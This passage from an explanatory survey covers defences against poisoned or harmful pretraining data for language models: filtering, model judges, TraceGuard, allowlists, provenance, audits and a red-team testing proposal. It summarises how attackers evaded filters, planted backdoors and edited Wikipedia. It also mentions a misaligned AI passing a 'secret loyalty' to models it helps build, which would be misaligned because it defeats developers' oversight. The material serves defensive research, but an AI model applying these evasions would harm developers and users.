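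In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic reported a smaller effect. They used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained models from scratch. Filtering lowered scores on questions about dangerous knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Scores on harmless subjects did not drop significantly.

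Chen and colleagues at Anthropic had first compared several classifiers on documents written by language models. The best was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a set of written instructions, which had an F1 score of 0.96. A much smaller model fine-tuned for the task scored 0.94. Sonnet was too expensive to run on the entire dataset, so the team tried it as a second step after the small model. This combination slightly raised the trained model's dangerous knowledge, even though no one was trying to evade the filter. The team suspects that the high test scores didn't carry over because real web pages differed too much from the artificial test documents.

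### Why these filters succeeded

Virologists write for other virologists, who search for technical terms and need them to follow the argument. Removing those terms to evade a filter would make a paper much less useful to them, and the author, unlike a spammer, gains nothing by getting it into a training set. Labelled papers are therefore a fair guide to other papers on the same topics, so a filter with high recall on the labelled papers should also catch most of the others.

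The attacker in *Deep Ignorance*'s fine-tuning tests arrives after pretraining, so they can't influence the pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues didn't test the blocklist on documents written to avoid it, so we can't tell from its 98% recall how many of those it would catch.

O'Brien and colleagues also suggest that filtering suits knowledge better than general tendencies. Precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, so a filter can remove most of the documents a model could learn them from. But a model doesn't need precise facts to be abusive or to attempt a harmful request. They cite two studies in which filtering out toxic and other harmful text sometimes made models easier to trick into misbehaving.

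Even knowledge filters must catch nearly everything to work. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on children's stories in English and Spanish while trying to keep it from learning Spanish. Filtering quickly lost its benefit when it missed even a few Spanish stories. Reserving part of the network for Spanish and deleting that part after training worked better, because the Spanish stories that the filter missed still mostly changed the reserved part. This method left the model's English somewhat worse than filtering did, and it slowed training by 6% in a larger test on Wikipedia.

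This method tolerates missed documents only on subjects the developer has already identified, so it wouldn't help against invented praise for a supplement that nobody has flagged. The same limit applies to *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), which alternates normal training on filtered text with steps that make the model worse at predicting the unwanted text. A one-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning to acquire the missing medical knowledge as a model trained with filtering alone.

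According to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), most leading developers now use basic data filtering for safety. The paper studies removing individual tokens instead of whole documents, so that developers can drop an unwanted passage and keep the text around it.

### Filtering text about misbehaving AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, used a filter to change a model's behaviour. They suspected that a model trained on stories and articles about treacherous AI learns to act the same way when a prompt identifies it as an AI assistant. Their blocklist covered general discussion of AI as well as negative portrayals of intelligent machines, and flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models with and without this text, then had the models choose between a good and a bad action in about 4,000 invented scenarios.

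| Training data | Bad choices, scenarios based on articles | Bad choices, scenarios based on textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus about 1% new text about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Filtering helped, but adding good examples helped far more. The added examples covered only the scenarios based on articles, so the improvement on the others suggests the models learned something general. After chat training, and with instructions to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained with the added examples still chose badly only 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on unfiltered data. But the models only had to choose between two written options, which is much easier than behaving well over a long task.

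O'Brien and colleagues had less success when they mixed false documents about the risky biology into the last stage of training, hoping to override what the models knew. This had no clear benefit over filtering and often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect the documents taught the models enough about the subject to guess better.

Adding reliable text could still help against manipulated beliefs, because a developer only has to recognise the subject at risk, not the manipulated documents. In the earlier example of 250 manipulated passages and 20 honest ones, adding 5,000 honest passages would cut the manipulated share from 93% to below 5%. A manipulator could respond by choosing a subject the developer hasn't thought of. The approach also doesn't help against a backdoor with an unknown trigger, and in the *Homeopathic Learning* experiment, clean examples made the planted behaviour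 stronger.

### Model judges

A developer can have a language model read every document and score its quality or safety, but this uses a lot of computation. Training takes about six calculations per parameter for each token, and reading takes about two. If a judge with J parameters reads the same text that a model with P parameters trains on, it increases the computation by a fraction J/(3P). A judge as large as the model would add a third, and one a hundredth of the size would add 0.3%. The actual increase is larger because the judge also has to read the text it rejects. To reduce this computation, O'Brien and colleagues ran their blocklist before their classifier.

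Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested judges that select fine-tuning data by quality in *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe!* Openly harmful examples tended to score low, so selection removed many of them. But in one test, the harmful share of the remaining data rose because the judge discarded an even larger share of the harmless examples. Examples that looked harmless but weakened a model's safety training scored about as well as ordinary ones.

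The researchers then optimised harmful examples to score well with one judge. When that judge discarded 90% of the data, it kept over 90% of these examples, and models trained on the selected data still gave harmful answers. The examples also scored well with other judges, so a developer might gain little by hiding which judge it uses. These judges measured quality, and a judge that screened for harm would probably catch more openly harmful text. But even a fully informed judge missed nearly all of the Phantom Transfer poison.

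Filters that judge whole documents can also miss bad comments on good pages. In Graf and colleagues' test of planted comments, a quality classifier kept 47% of the pages it received that had comments. It gave each page a single score, so a good article could get a page accepted despite a bad comment.

### Duplicates and shared patterns

Software can find near-duplicates by breaking two documents into short sequences of words and calculating

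overlap = (sequences in both documents) / (sequences in either document).

Near-duplicate removal drops one of two documents if their overlap is high. Graf and colleagues' planted comments averaged under 40 words. If two otherwise different 1,000-word pages contain the same comment, their overlap is about 2%, so both pages stay.

Even if an attacker rewords every copy, the texts still have to push the model in one direction. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used this idea in *TraceGuard*, a defence for datasets of pictures and accompanying text. They reasoned that a small set of poisoned examples can change a model only if the examples repeat some pattern and reinforce one another. TraceGuard looks for relationships across the whole dataset, such as similar pictures with unrelated captions, or one phrase that keeps appearing with very different pictures. It ranks every example on each measure,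 looks for examples near the top of several rankings, and uses the data to set how many to remove.

Across 19 versions of published attacks, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones. The best of the other filters removed 46.9% of the poisoned examples and 23% of the clean ones. In 13 of the 19 cases, the attack succeeded at most 1% of the time on models trained on data filtered by TraceGuard. But in one case, TraceGuard removed 91% of the poisoned examples and the attack still worked 94% of the time, about as often as before. For such an attack, the number of poisoned examples that remain matters more than the share removed.

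The researchers then tested attackers who knew exactly how TraceGuard works:

- In two attacks, the attacker varied the wording, and TraceGuard still caught all the poison.
- When the attacker in one of these also changed the pictures, TraceGuard caught as little as 1% of the poison. But the changes had already cut the attack's success rate from 87% to 8% without any filter.
- In a third attack, varying the wording cut TraceGuard's recall to 13%, and the success rate after filtering rose from 1.6% to 16.5%.

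In the second result, the attacker could evade the filter only by giving up most of the attack's effect, which is what a defender hopes for. The third result shows that some attackers can evade filtering without giving up that much.

TraceGuard has other weaknesses. In one attack, it missed the poison at every share the researchers tried below 5%, and the 250 documents in the gibberish experiment made up far less than 1% of the training data. TraceGuard also removed 5% to 10% of the data from poison-free datasets, and 20% from one that combined several sources. Several of its measurements compare pictures with text, so it would need substantial changes to work on text alone.

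### Trusted sources and delayed copies

An allowlist names the sources a developer will use and excludes everything else. A new propaganda site is therefore kept out unless the developer adds it to the list. But an allowlist also excludes most of the web. Wikipedia, an obvious candidate for any allowlist, supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Olmo 3's data, according to Graf and colleagues.

Manipulators can respond by writing on an approved site. Carlini and colleagues studied timed edits to Wikipedia and estimated that 22 of the 35 non-English editions they examined were easier to poison this way than the English one. Developers of models for those languages also tend to rely more on Wikipedia.

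Developers can also license text from publishers. To get a claim into a newspaper that has editors, a manipulator has to get it past them. But licensed text can also come from Reddit, where some marketers post without disclosing that they are marketers. A licence gives a developer someone to complain to, but the supplier may know little about who wrote each post.

Carlini and colleagues proposed two defences for Wikipedia, random and delayed snapshots, which work against short-lived manipulation. They estimated that editors of the English edition take an average of 2.5 hours to revert vandalism. If Wikipedia copied its articles in random order over 24 hours, vandalism reverted after 2.5 hours would have about a 2.5/24 chance of being copied, so roughly 90% of articles would be safe.

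If Wikipedia delayed its snapshots, it would have to accept only trusted editors' corrections during the wait. Otherwise, an attacker could use that time to make more edits. The main drawback of both methods is a short delay.

An attacker could respond by restoring the edit from new accounts or choosing articles that few people watch. Carlini and colleagues also warn of gradual changes that seem valid to human reviewers but affect a model. Delaying the copy only helps if somebody corrects the text in the meantime, so it doesn't help with the average web page, which nobody reviews.

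### Keeping records of where text came from

Provenance is a record of where data came from and who could have altered it. For a web page, this might include the address, the time of the crawl, a cryptographic hash to reveal later changes, and a list of the programs that processed the text. Carlini and colleagues also suggest public logs like those that record websites' security certificates, which would prevent a dataset's maintainer from secretly giving different versions to different users.

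These records protect text after it is collected, but a planted comment can have an accurate record. Graf and colleagues therefore propose using information about who could write on each page. Developers could treat comments separately from articles, give less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, and compare successive copies of a page to find new comments. The team hasn't tested these ideas. Manipulators could move to sites that require an account, and giving less weight to open pages would also reduce the influence of honest commenters.

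Records also help after researchers expose a campaign, because a developer can use them to find every document from the same sources and check which models have already trained on those documents. Removing the documents protects only future models, which is why DFRLab advises filtering before training.

### Requiring several sources to agree

Carlini and colleagues suggest trusting an item only if it appears on many different websites. Suppose a manipulator has a 10% chance of getting a false claim onto any one site, and the developer requires three sites to agree. If the three attempts are independent, the claim has a 0.1³, or 0.1%, chance of passing. If one company owns all three sites, the chance is still 10%.

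A simple count of websites would favour the Pravda network and anyone who uses a press release service. The developer would need to know who owns each site and whether it copied from another, which is difficult for millions of domains. The rule would also discard facts that only one source has reported, such as a local newspaper's account of a council meeting. Carlini and colleagues left the details to future work.

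### Auditing the trained model

Auditors look for planted behaviour in the finished model instead of the data, by asking the model many questions or examining its activations. This works regardless of how the manipulated text got past the filter, as long as its effect is visible. Direct questioning exposed the simple Phantom Transfer models, though it also raised some false alarms.

Backdoors are harder to find when auditors don't know the trigger. There are 26¹⁰, or about 141 trillion, possible strings of ten lower-case letters, so auditors can't try them all. A false claim the model has learned about an obscure product is also easy to miss, because the auditor has to think to ask about it. By the time an audit finds anything, the developer has already paid for the training.

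### Forethought's proposal

*ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (January 2026), a self-described rough note from the research organisation Forethought, proposes a way to combine and test these defences but contains no experimental results. It concerns a much more powerful opponent than a company posting on Reddit. A foreign state, an employee or a misaligned AI system might give a future model a "secret loyalty", so that the model works for somebody's hidden purposes and passes the loyalty on to models it helps to build.

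Forethought wants AI companies to prevent anyone from replacing a deployed model with another, audit each model after training, and keep a tamper-proof record of all its training data. The record would make it harder to add poisoned data unnoticed, and companies could use it to filter data before training and guide audits afterwards. Forethought suspects that leading companies do only the audits.

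The note also describes a way to test such defences. One team builds the best filters and audits it can, then freezes them. A second team tries to poison a model without being caught, and gets more and more help until it succeeds. It may add large amounts of poisoned data, retry against the frozen defences, or study the model midway through training. The successful attack then stays fixed while the defenders improve. This avoids a weakness of many filter tests, which use bad text that nobody has adapted to get past the filter.

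If the defenders still can't win, Forethought suggests giving them extra protections, such as keeping the details of the filter within a small group so that an attacker can't practise against it. Testing the filter first against attackers with full access would show how much the defence depends on that secrecy, which matters because someone inside the group could be the attacker or could leak the details.

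A tamper-proof record is better at stopping an insider who secretly adds data than someone who posts on the open web, because the crawler would collect the post as usual and the record would list it correctly. Forethought still considers such records the most effective long-term approach. But it would put slightly more research effort into defences that don't need them (about 55%, compared with 40%), because companies may not have the records in time.

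### Comparing the defences

The entries on cost and secrecy in this table are partly judgements, since few of the experiments measured either.

| Defence | What it mainly stops | Main cost | Is secrecy needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic blocklist and classifier | Knowledge in text whose authors aren't disguising it | Under 1% of training computation, plus lost harmless text | No |
| Adding reliable text | False beliefs on subjects the developer expects | Finding or writing the text | No, though it helps to hide which subjects are covered |
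| Model judges | Openly harmful text in any wording | Computation for every token | Yes, and it may not be enough |
| Removing duplicates | Mass copying | Low | No |
| Searching for shared patterns, as TraceGuard does | Groups of examples that reinforce one another | Comparing the whole dataset, and losing 5% or more of clean data | Not always, but some informed attackers get through |
| Allowlists and licensed sources | New or unknown websites | Most of the web, or licence fees | No |
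| Random or delayed snapshots | Short-lived vandalism | Slightly older text | Only for the timing of random snapshots |
| Provenance records | Changes after collection | Storage and engineering | No, but the records must be tamper-proof |
| Agreement between independent sources | Claims planted in one place | True facts with only one source | No |
| Audits of the trained model | Planted behaviour that appears without a trigger | Testing, and retraining if the model fails | Helpful against attackers who can practise |
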